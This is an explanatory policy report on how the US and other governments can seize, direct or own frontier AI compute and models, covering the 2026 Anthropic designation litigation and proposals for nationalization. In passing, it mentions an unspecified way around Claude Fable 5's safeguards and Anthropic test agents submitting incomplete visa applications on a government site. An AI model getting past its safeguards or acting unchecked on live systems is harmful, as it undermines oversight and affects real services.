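Temporarily seizing a business can also be expensive for the government. During the Second World War, the Army took over the Kimball Laundry in Omaha for more than three years. The Supreme Court held in 1949 that the Army owed the owners more than rent, because the laundry's customers had gone elsewhere. A developer could make the same claim if the government used its clusters for a year, and its customers would be worth far more than the laundry's.

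Unlike physical property, model weights can be copied while the company keeps the original, so the company would lose only its exclusive control. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court treated trade secrets as property and held that the government might owe compensation for disclosing them, since their value depends on keeping others out. By the same reasoning, copying secret weights would probably count as a taking, but this is untested. A court would also struggle to value the copy, because free models may soon match it.

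### The limit on seizure

In April 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers were about to strike. President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills. The companies kept title, and Sawyer told their presidents to keep running the mills on the government's behalf. Truman relied on his general powers as President and commander-in-chief.

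The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that President Truman had acted unlawfully when he seized steel mills. Congress had passed laws allowing seizure under certain conditions, which Truman had not met, and in 1947 it had considered and rejected a general power to seize plants in labour disputes. Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion set out what became the usual test for such cases. Under that test, a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against Congress's wishes.

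A president who seized a frontier developer would therefore need to point to a statute. He or she could cite the Selective Service Act of 1948, which lets the President place orders for "articles or materials" that Congress has approved exclusively for the armed forces, and take over a plant whose owner won't supply them. A court might accept a data centre as a plant, but it would have more trouble treating a model that also has civilian uses as an article exclusively for the armed forces.

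*Youngstown* gives a developer little protection if Congress agrees with the President. jhallard assumes that a government will rewrite the law or invoke emergency powers when the stakes are high enough. That may be right, but the developer would still have its claim to compensation.

### Putting the government's orders first

The Defense Production Act also lets the President make companies accept defence orders and fill them before others. Governments have used the Act to expand aluminium and titanium production, redirect medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic, and build up supplies of strategic minerals. Most of its powers are temporary, so Congress has to keep renewing them.

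A priority order affects operation, because the company still runs its plant but no longer decides whose work comes first. The Act covers services and facilities as well as goods, so it suits compute quite well. Cloud companies already sell computing time in standard units, and the government could require them to fill its orders first.

It is much less clear how priority orders apply to model weights. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier may normally refuse a priority order if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something it doesn't supply. A developer could argue that its limits on use are terms of sale. If the government wanted a model retrained to stop refusing certain tasks, the developer could also argue that it doesn't supply such a product. A similar exception covers things a company makes only for its own use, which might protect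 unreleased models. The Commerce Department can override these exceptions, but no court has decided whether it could do so for a model.

The Act can also compel companies to provide information. In 2023, the Biden administration used it in an executive order that required developers to report safety-test results and large computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Cairo Review describes the 2023 order as the start of exceptional state access to information about private models and clusters, though the order transferred none of the four rights.

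### Stopping a release

Export controls are the government's most direct power over release. The Commerce Department can require a licence to send controlled technology abroad or give it to a foreign national inside the United States. It can also impose the requirement on a single company by letter, as it did to Nvidia in 2022 for some of its AI chips.

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule requiring a licence to export the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. That May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The rule exempted weights that anyone could download. It also did not settle how to treat a foreign customer's use of a model over the internet, since the weights never leave the developer's servers. The Commerce Department has generally not treated remote use of software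 as an export of the software.

Secrecy laws cover even less. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can order an inventor to keep a patent application secret, and thousands of these orders are in force. But a developer can avoid the Act by not applying for patents on its training methods. Officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, apart from special cases such as the Restricted Data rules for nuclear weapons, so they can't classify a private company's weights merely because the model is dangerous.

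A ban on publishing weights would also face a free-speech challenge. Two federal appeals courts treated encryption source code as speech in 1999 and 2000, although the first withdrew its opinion before the case ended. Unlike source code, which people can read, weights are numbers that even their developers barely understand, so a court could decide the challenge either way.

### Guarding the weights

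The US has no general law on how a private company must guard its model weights, but the government can set security terms for companies that want government contracts. Defense contractors that hold certain sensitive information must follow federal security standards and report cyber incidents within 72 hours. These duties protect the government's information and the systems that handle it, so they don't automatically cover every copy of the weights that a developer keeps for other customers.

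Anthropic went through several of these checks. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), it received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In June 2025, Claude also received approval for unclassified work at the highest level of the government's cloud-security programme. A contract could in principle apply similar terms to all of a developer's weights, but the developer could decline it unless a statute made the terms compulsory.

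### The dispute over Claude

The first major test of these powers began as a contract dispute. The Department of War, as the Defense Department has called itself since September 2025, had been using versions of Claude for national security work through other companies' platforms. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic had no access to these versions once they were deployed. Anthropic couldn't see how the department used them and had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy. The department and its suppliers held and ran the models, while Anthropic still owned them and limited their use by contract.

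In autumn 2025, the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei told the department that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. The company also argued that AI had made forms of surveillance possible that existing law didn't address.

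On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree or be declared a supply-chain risk. He also warned that the department might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide its services without the restrictions. The judge later remarked that the two measures were contradictory, since using the Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security and the designation treated it as a threat.

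Anthropic refused, and the department chose the designation. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. In early March, he formally designated Anthropic under two statutes. The department's chief information officer then ordered Anthropic's products removed from the department's systems within 180 days, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

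None of this gave the department any right over Claude. The department could refuse to use Claude and make its contractors do the same, hoping that Anthropic or the next developer would give in. This put real but limited pressure on Anthropic, which told a court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic's revenue still grew several-fold in 2026.

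### Two courts disagree

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9, because the two statutes send challenges to different places.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She held that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The first statute, section 3252 of title 10, also didn't fit the facts, because it deals with sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could secretly access the deployed models. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings nobody can inspect, and argued instead that it didn't trust the company. Judge Lin accepted that the department could choose its own suppliers.

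In April, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the designation under the second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On September 25 it upheld that designation by two votes to one. The statute covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, insert unwanted functions or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it not to do certain things, whatever the company's motive. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the court also gave weight to Anthropic's theoretical ability to send the department updated software.

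Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She wrote that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain*, a Formosa Deportiva article that is apparently a repost of an ABC News report.

Her reading seems closer to the purpose of a law about sabotage. The majority's definition has no obvious limit, because every developer trains its models to refuse some requests. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the ruling could put other American suppliers at risk if their restrictions conflict with what the government wants. But the department's worry had some basis, because a commander can read a contract before an operation but can't easily find out what a model will refuse to do.

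The D.C. Circuit's ruling leaves the exclusion in force for defence work, despite Anthropic's victory in California. On October 13 Anthropic asked for a rehearing, including by the full court. The government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

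### The June directives and Fable 5

While the lawsuits continued, President Trump signed an executive order on June 2 inviting developers to let officials examine their strongest models up to 30 days before public release. Participation is voluntary. Buntz (2026), in *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder*, reports that Trump had planned to sign a version with a 90-day window on May 21. He cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand, after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks argued that the order would slow American companies in competing with China.

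According to the Cairo Review, the order rejects licensing and offers developers confidential testing against classified benchmarks. Several AI executives reportedly believe that the government now expects early access whatever the order says. A company that depends on officials for power, permits and contracts may find such a request hard to refuse, but it is still easier to resist than a licensing requirement because refusing breaks no law.

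Trump signed a second directive on June 5, on military and intelligence use of AI. Buntz describes it as a framework for getting advanced and reliable AI to "America's warfighters and intelligence professionals" while ensuring they use it responsibly. The directive would make the government a more active customer, but buying access wouldn't by itself change who owns or holds a developer's weights. The same day, Trump raised the idea of a public ownership stake in AI companies.

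The government went further later that month when it temporarily restricted Claude Fable 5. Officials gave Anthropic no specifics about the supposed way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic thought the problem was limited and didn't justify broad restrictions.

This was the clearest shift in 2026 in who decides whether a model is released, because it affected a model that Anthropic had judged ready for the public. The legal basis is much less clear. The Cairo Review describes cloud providers, developers, intelligence agencies and White House officials improvising a decision, and concludes that nobody had settled who had the authority to make it. An export-control letter could have restricted foreign access, but it would be a poor way to control what Americans may use in the United States.

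### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a White House accord on "super intelligence", the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". Amazon and Microsoft didn't sign, although both host other companies' models.

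The accord now has deadlines. After a meeting on December 3, the White House said the companies had agreed to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026 (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)). By the same date, they are to announce a process for checking that models don't enter computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, and each company "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then. Missing a deadline would embarrass a company, but the statement mentions no penalty. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported at the time of the signing that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force.

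On October 4, 2026, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials who will recommend how the government should oversee AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. The group has 120 days to report, but sources differ on the start date. MeriTalk (2026) implies that the period began with the announcement, which makes the deadline February 1, 2027. Stan (2026) counts from October 15, when the group adopted its charter, which makes the deadline February 12. The group had published no recommendations by early December.

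Mandatory incident reporting is the most likely new requirement. Clayton told an interviewer that the group was considering it, and cited a case in which Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the State Department's website during testing. The group has already warned developers that it won't tolerate "delayed notification". But according to Stan, it discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting. Developers may also hesitate to report problems with their models to Emil Michael, the defence official who will build the reporting system, because he wrote the memorandum that justified Anthropic's designation.

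The Justice Department announced its own task force on November 5. It will coordinate investigations and lawsuits and advise on legislation, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. The task force adds no powers, though it could make existing ones easier to use.

Congress could grant the authority the government lacks. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers. A draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligent AI. The Cairo Review reads this as contingency planning. Neither proposal binds developers unless it becomes law.

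### Soft nationalization or ordinary government?

| Step in 2026 | Right affected | Was it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to use the Defense Production Act | Release authority, had it succeeded | No |
| Order to contractors to end all business with Anthropic | None transferred; pressure on release authority | Yes, until a court stopped it |
| Exclusion from defence contracts | None transferred; pressure on release authority | Yes, for the department and its contractors |
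| June 2 order on review before release | Release authority, slightly | No |
| June 5 national security directive | None clearly | On agencies, not developers |
| Fable 5 restriction | Release authority | Apparently, but on an unclear legal basis |
| White House accord | Operation, through internal controls and audits | No |
| Super Intelligence Force | None so far | No, it makes recommendations |

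The Cairo Review argues that soft nationalization, in which state control grows while developers keep ownership, is already under way. It predicts that the government will first demand information, then attach conditions to training and release, and later bring developers into classified work with priority access to chips and power. Outright nationalization would become a serious option only if these stages failed or a crisis intervened. The triggers it describes include a model with an alarming new capability, a major training run that officials learned about too late, military dependence on AI and a Chinese breakthrough.

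On the other reading, the government is acting like any large customer and regulator. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government's side in the litigation, takes roughly this view of the Anthropic case. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer 2026) argues that a company is free to criticise the government and decline its business, but that the military must be able to rely on a critical supplier that doesn't reserve control over lawful uses. Navies and air forces have long rejected equipment that didn't meet their requirements, and this wasn't considered nationalization.

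The procurement reading explains the department's decision to stop buying Claude, but not the order to contractors to end all dealings with Anthropic, because ordinary customers can't tell their other suppliers whom to trade with. It also doesn't explain the Fable 5 restriction, which had nothing to do with a purchase. Regulation might explain that restriction, but regulators normally act under a published rule and give the company reasons it can challenge.

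The Cairo Review's prediction of a steady progression is also doubtful. Title and custody haven't shifted. The only clearly binding measures covered what the government and its contractors could buy. Companies got the review window cut from 90 days to 30, and the 2023 reporting duty, which the Cairo Review gives as its example of the first stage, lasted less than 15 months. Only release authority has shifted, so far through requests and a single emergency.

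A foreign bank that builds its software on an American model can't predict improvised restrictions, so it has a reason to prefer weights it can download and keep. A clear statute would reduce this problem. The Cairo Review expects each expansion of Washington's discretion to make open models, especially Chinese ones, more attractive.

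## How do China, Europe and other governments divide ownership?

Outside the United States, only China has several developers close to the frontier, and private companies own most of the leading models there too. Other governments have mostly put their money into compute, because buying chips is easier than building a leading model.

### China's computing network

In China, state-owned telecom companies such as China Mobile, local governments, and private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent all build data centres. The official totals for compute don't show how much each owns.

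China had 1,590 EFLOPS of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to the National Data Administration figure in Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power*. One EFLOPS is a quintillion calculations a second. Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) puts the total at 2,185 EFLOPS by June 2026, up 177% in a year. The industry ministry wants 9,800 EFLOPS by 2030, according to City News Service's *China's Telecom Blueprint Pairs 6G Ambitions With AI Infrastructure Push*.

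These totals are hard to compare with foreign estimates. An Nvidia H100 chip does about a thousandth of an EFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic. If the official figure uses the same format, China had the equivalent of 1.6 million H100s at the end of 2025. Abecassis and colleagues counted only 231,000 that October. Their count misses many sites, while the official total probably includes many old, idle or scattered machines that could not train a frontier model together.

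The government is trying to connect these machines. Its national platform monitored 1,129 computing facilities at the end of 2025 but could schedule work on only 110 EFLOPS, about 7% of the AI total. So the state can apparently monitor far more compute than it can assign. Xinhua describes a marketplace on a related platform, where more than 200 providers offer computing services to over 10,000 business users.

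State companies also build and power some of the largest sites. China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) reports that China Mobile is developing gigawatt-level parks. Global Times' *Inner Mongolia accelerates computing power network construction to boost AI, digital economy* reports that Inner Mongolia has about a seventh of the country's AI computing capacity, and that data centres there pay less than half as much for electricity as those around Beijing or Shanghai. Huadian, a state-owned power company, supplies one cluster there with wind and solar power over a dedicated line.

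Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that China plans to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on data centres over five years, with Chinese suppliers providing at least 80% of technology such as AI chips. *Партнер России потратит почти 300 миллиардов долларов на развитие ИИ* (2026), Lenta.ru's article on the report, notes that Chinese data centres cost less to build than American ones. Even so, the plan averages $59 billion a year, only about 8% of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend in 2026. Counting Chinese private companies' own spending would narrow the gap somewhat.

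### Steering private developers

The Cairo Review argues that Beijing has less need to seize AI developers because it can already steer them. It can buy their products, allocate compute to them, instruct them through officials and the Communist Party, and require them to register their services.

China's registration rules give the state some control over which generative AI services reach the public. Since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the public in mainland China has had to pass a security assessment and file its algorithm if the service could influence public opinion. The service must also uphold "core socialist values". By the end of 2025, companies had completed filings for 748 services. But the rules don't cover models that a company uses only internally, so they give officials little control over what developers train.

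Compute and procurement give the Chinese state influence earlier in the process. According to the Cairo Review, the agency that supervises China's central state companies has pressed them to invest in compute and support AI projects. American export controls have made advanced chips scarce in China, so developers there have a strong reason to stay on good terms with any supplier.

The Communist Party's role is harder to observe. Chinese law requires companies to support the activities of Party branches on their premises, and the Party's constitution calls for a branch wherever three or more members work. In 2021 a state-backed entity bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, a small stake that matters because it came with one of the three board seats.

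According to the Cairo Review, Beijing would consider harsher measures if an indispensable developer resisted its guidance, if a model caused a serious incident, or if there was a threat of war over Taiwan. An American breakthrough or a move by Chinese developers to train on clusters abroad could have the same effect. Even then, the Cairo Review expects Beijing to try tighter licensing, compulsory government access and control over compute before taking ownership.

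This is a plausible account of why private ownership has survived in a country whose government could end it quickly. But it's an opinion essay, and its central claim is hard to test because a company that obeys the government looks much the same from outside as one that happens to agree with it.

### How far does Beijing direct DeepSeek?

DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer, grew with little visible state involvement. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded it himself and controlled 89.5% of it in May 2026, according to Exame's *Fundo estatal da China quer liderar rodada que deve avaliar DeepSeek* (2026).

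In June 2026 DeepSeek raised about $7.4 billion, partly from Liang, in its first funding round to include outside investors. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* reports that most of the outsiders had to invest through a partnership managed by Liang, which gave them no votes and barred them from selling for five years. China's National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund was the exception. The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round* reports that the fund invested directly, received voting rights and may sell at any time, but adds that Reuters could not verify the terms.

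Liang himself contributed about 20 billion yuan ($3 billion), and Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, concludes that he kept control. The state fund probably can't outvote him, but it may learn more about the company than the other investors do, and Liang would find it hard to ignore a shareholder that represents the government. Some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions joined a later round, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*.

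State investors invested in Zhipu, another leading developer, much earlier. HotNews.ro's *Unul dintre „tigrii AI” chinezești obține o finanțare uriașă* cites a Reuters report from March 2025 that a fund backed by the city of Hangzhou had put money into the company, a few months after a state-backed Beijing investor did. Part of the aim was to attract AI business to Hangzhou, so the state investor in these deals can be a city competing with other cities.

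The most specific evidence of state direction is a Financial Times report from August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips. Training ran into repeated technical problems, and the company went back to Nvidia's chips for training while trying to use Huawei's to run the model. DeepSeek's V4, released in April 2026, runs on Huawei chips. If the report is right, official pressure influenced an important technical decision, but DeepSeek could still return to Nvidia when Huawei's chips didn't work well enough for training.

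Accounts differ on how much Chinese AI developers work with the military. The Cairo Review finds no sign that they are deeply involved in the country's military industry. A senior State Department official told journalists in June 2025 that DeepSeek was willingly helping Chinese military and intelligence operations, but the US government didn't publish proof.

Outsiders know little about any of this because DeepSeek is a private company and doesn't routinely have to disclose its affairs. Reuters had to work out the valuation in *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $52 billion* (2026) from a stock-exchange filing by a luggage maker that had indirectly bought 0.0114% of the company. Reuters also reported that DeepSeek was preparing to list its shares in Shanghai. A prospectus would show who owns the company but probably wouldn't describe private conversations with officials.

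### The European Union's factories and gigafactories

The European Union owns public supercomputers through EuroHPC, a joint body of the EU and participating countries. One of them is JUPITER, which has about 24,000 AI chips. EuroHPC legally owns it, while the Jülich research centre in Germany houses and runs it. Many of these supercomputers now serve "AI factories", which offer compute and technical help to researchers and small companies.

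The EU has moved towards private ownership for the larger "gigafactories". The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2026) caps the EU's contribution at 17% of the cost of the computing equipment and requires the participating countries to pay at least as much. A consortium, usually led by companies, pays the rest and all the running costs. If the EU pays its maximum and the countries only match it, the consortium pays 66% of the equipment cost.

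The regulation let EuroHPC either own a share of the equipment for at least five years or buy time on it, and EuroHPC chose to buy time. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) describes the public bodies as an "anchor customer" for up to seven sites that consortia will build and operate.

The public share of computing time depends on how much public money goes into the equipment. EuroHPC's governing board sets the conditions for using the EU's part of that time. Access is free for public bodies, EU-funded research projects, and smaller companies' innovation work. The EU may also award free time by competition to projects developing open frontier models, which they must make widely available to European authorities, scientists and businesses. These access rules don't give the EU ownership of any model.

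Most of the money isn't available yet. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* gives the maximum EU funding for four smaller projects and three larger ones:

- Phase one: 4 × €100 million + 3 × €200 million = €1 billion
- Phase two: 4 × €400 million + 3 × €800 million = €4 billion

Matching national money would bring the public total to €10 billion, but most of it has to come from the EU's budget for 2028 onwards. The EU has committed only about €1 billion, and the chips will still be American (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*).

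The schedule has also slipped. Bids were originally due on November 12, 2026, but EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) now gives deadlines of December 3 for one group of projects and February 4, 2027, for the other, because some countries needed more time to approve the money. The sites have up to 18 months after signing to start operating, so few are likely to open before late 2028, whereas Abecassis and colleagues had expected five by 2027.

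Europe's leading developer, the French company Mistral, is private. Its largest outside investor is ASML, a Dutch maker of chip equipment, and France's public investment bank owns a small stake. The EU has more power over the release of models than over who owns them. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can require a company to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model that poses a serious risk across the EU.

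### Britain

The British government paid for Isambard-AI, a research supercomputer with 5,448 Nvidia chips, and the University of Bristol runs it. Researchers and some small companies apply for time on it. In 2025 the government promised to expand public research compute twentyfold by 2030.

Britain has classed commercial data centres as critical national infrastructure since September 2024. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, lists this among signs that governments no longer want to depend entirely on private or foreign AI. But the designation mainly affects emergency planning and help during cyberattacks. It doesn't transfer ownership or let ministers decide what runs on the machines.

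Google DeepMind, the best-known AI developer in Britain, has belonged to Google since 2014. A law passed in 2021 lets ministers block takeovers of AI companies on national security grounds. Britain also took the company that runs its nuclear warhead sites into public ownership in 2021, but it hasn't tried to do the same with an AI developer.

### India

India subsidises compute that private companies own. Under the IndiaAI Mission, a programme worth more than ₹10,300 crore (about $1.1 billion), data-centre companies supply the chips and the government pays up to 40% of the cost for selected developers. Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru, received an allocation of 4,096 H100 chips, according to Hindustan Times' *Should the government own a piece of AI companies?*

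The government may get shares in return. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* describes a plan for Sarvam to issue securities that would convert into a 1–2% stake. Das's *Sarvam open to govt owning stake in frontier model firms* reports that Sarvam's co-founder is open to state ownership, but the stake was only a reported proposal.

A similar deal with a smaller start-up has gone further. Mint's *Centre leads Soket AI’s $27 million seed round amid sovereign AI push* reports that in December 2026 the government committed $21 million to Soket AI, nearly 78% of its first funding round. The money will convert into shares at a discount when Soket next raises money at an agreed share price.

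Harish Mehta, a founder of India's main software industry association, told Hindustan Times that a model loses much of its value when its researchers leave. Other Indian technology executives quoted in Raj's *What Centre's proposed stake in Sarvam means for India's AI ambitions* think the government should concentrate on shared compute and take equity only in exceptional cases.

The subsidy seems to give officials little say over a company's business. Sarvam announced that it would also run open models for customers, including several Chinese models (Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*). This caused a public argument because the government had supported Sarvam so that India would have its own models. A 1% stake would not have let the government stop the plan either, unless the shares came with special rights.

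### The Gulf

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia come closest to state ownership of both model weights and training compute. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, which builds data centres and develops Arabic-language models. A government research institute in Abu Dhabi developed the Falcon models. G42, a technology company chaired by the Emirati national security adviser, is building a one-gigawatt cluster for OpenAI and its partners.

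Gulf funds have also bought stakes in American developers. Abu Dhabi's MGX has invested in OpenAI, and Qatar's sovereign fund has invested in Anthropic. These minority stakes give the funds a share of any profits but no right to direct the models.

A state that owns its data centres may still need another state's permission to buy chips for them. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. The US government therefore has some control over compute it does not own.

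### Which arrangement is most common?

| | Title to large compute | Title to leading models | What the state can direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | State companies, local governments and private firms | Mostly private firms, with some state shareholders | Public AI services, some compute, state customers |
| European Union | EuroHPC for some supercomputers, consortia for gigafactories | Private firms | Its own computing time, release under the AI Act |
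| Britain | Public bodies for research machines, private firms for the rest | Private firms, often foreign | Research time, takeovers |
| India | Mostly private firms | Private firms | Who gets subsidised chips |
| UAE and Saudi Arabia | Mostly state-linked companies | State bodies and state-linked companies | Their own companies, within US chip conditions |

Most often, governments support compute while private developers own the models. More governments are taking equity stakes, but most of the known stakes are small or come with few rights. States rarely develop models themselves. Besides the Gulf models, the main example is Apertus, an open model that two Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre released in 2025. None of these models has been among the world's most capable.

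The public clusters are also small. Amazon's New Carlisle campus had the equivalent of roughly 300,000 H100s in mid-2025 and has grown since. JUPITER, whose chips are similar to H100s, has about 8% of that number, Isambard-AI has 2% and Sarvam's allocation is 1.4%. A gigafactory must have at least three to four times as many advanced chips as the most powerful AI factories. With JUPITER as the baseline, the minimum is 72,000 to 96,000 chips, or about a quarter to a third of what New Carlisle had in mid-2025. The first gigafactory is likely to open three years after that date.

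Most of these governments have never had a frontier developer to nationalize, so their choices are weak evidence of whether they would leave one in private hands. China's choice is better evidence because the country has strong developers and a government able to take them over. The government has so far left most of them with private owners, but it also needs them to catch up with the United States and might act differently toward a developer that had taken the lead.

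## What forms of public ownership have been proposed for frontier AI?

Governments have mostly limited themselves to small stakes and shared computing time, but some researchers and politicians, especially in the United States, want the public to own much more. The most far-reaching proposal is a single national project. Others would turn failed developers into public laboratories, build public AI alongside private firms, give the public shares, or pool the resources of allied states. These proposals differ greatly in which of the four rights they would transfer.

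### A single national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would be running a project to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) by 2027 or 2028. He thought such a system could decide a war, and that no government would leave it to a start-up that couldn't keep its weights from Chinese spies. He expected the leading researchers to move to a secure site and the government to take command of the project. The companies would survive and work with the government much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin work with the Pentagon. They might therefore still own much of their property but lose the power to decide whether to release their models. No such project had begun by early December 2026, but the period he named isn't over.

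In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people at every mental task. The Commission mainly asked for long-term contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and for the highest priority rating on defence orders for their supplies. Although the program's name suggests a state enterprise, the companies would presumably keep their weights and clusters under such contracts, and the government would be a very large customer.

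Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a central project might not require formal nationalization. A President might use the Defense Production Act to put defence orders first and to control how scarce materials, services and facilities are distributed, and so reserve the largest clusters for the government's project. The government would then control access to that compute without taking ownership of anything. Private developers would keep their shares, offices and existing weights, but they would have nowhere to train their next models.

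She adds that lawyers dispute whether the Act authorizes this, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. Reserving whole clusters would also cut off their commercial customers.

Most of her paper deals with how to run such a project safely. Congress would create a board of technical experts with legal power to approve or refuse the training of new models. Technical staff would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever they increased computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a dangerous ability on a set list. Both staff and leaders could trigger an emergency pause. She suggests handling urgent warnings with a system like CRITIC, which American intelligence agencies set up in 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

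In this design, the government has custody and operates the project, and the board has much of the authority over releases. Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't specify who would own the weights. The board could refuse a dangerous training run more easily than a company's board, because no domestic competitor would be about to start the same run.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) compare a US national project with three other paths. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that thinks advanced AI will probably cause human extinction unless governments stop its development. They rate the risk of misuse by terrorists and criminals as low under a national project and high under light regulation of private firms, because a single project could guard its models and limit their spread. But they rate the risk of war as high under a national project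 and only medium under light regulation, since other countries might attack or sabotage a project meant to give the United States control of AI. They rate the risk of losing control of the AI as high in both cases.

These ratings are the authors' judgements, and someone less worried about extinction would rate the paths differently. Their point about war depends less on that worry, because a country that fears a rival's project has reason to act before the project succeeds, even if it isn't worried about extinction.

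Hastings-Woodhouse answers that the project should keep the option of giving up the race. She proposes a division to monitor foreign AI programmes and prepare for diplomacy, as well as research on how to verify an international agreement. Both would help, but if Congress had funded the project to beat China, stopping while China continued would be politically hard.

### Turning developers into public laboratories

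A collapse in the AI market would make it cheaper for the government to acquire AI developers. In August 2026, security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (not Senator Bernie Sanders) proposed in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the government take over both companies if investors abandon them.

Schneier and Sanders doubt that selling frontier models will ever be reliably profitable, because each model loses its value quickly and the best ones are so similar that prices stay low. Yet millions of people find the products useful. They argue that if investors won't pay for something the public values, the public should own it. They expect public models to be more transparent, carry no advertising and use only properly licensed data. They think one public programme would waste less electricity than several companies training similar models.

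One proposal would split each AI company in two. Public agencies resembling the national laboratories would develop the models under congressional supervision. Local or regional bodies would run the computing as a utility, like water or electricity, under strict pricing rules. The state would therefore hold all four rights over the weights, while the local or regional bodies would hold title to the compute.

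The split would be hard to carry out because both developers rely mainly on other companies' data centres, so the government would get few clusters to hand to the utilities. It would have to buy others from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and other companies, though they might be cheap after a crash. If the developers went bankrupt, the government could avoid most of their enormous commitments to buy compute, because a buyer in bankruptcy can usually choose which contracts to keep.

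Pay is a bigger problem. Schneier and Sanders want salaries in line with the civil service and would let dissatisfied researchers leave. But contractors run nearly all the national laboratories, partly because this allows higher pay than the civil service offers. The two suggest that after a crash few private labs could still offer much higher pay. That may be true of start-ups, but Google and Meta could keep funding AI research with advertising revenue.

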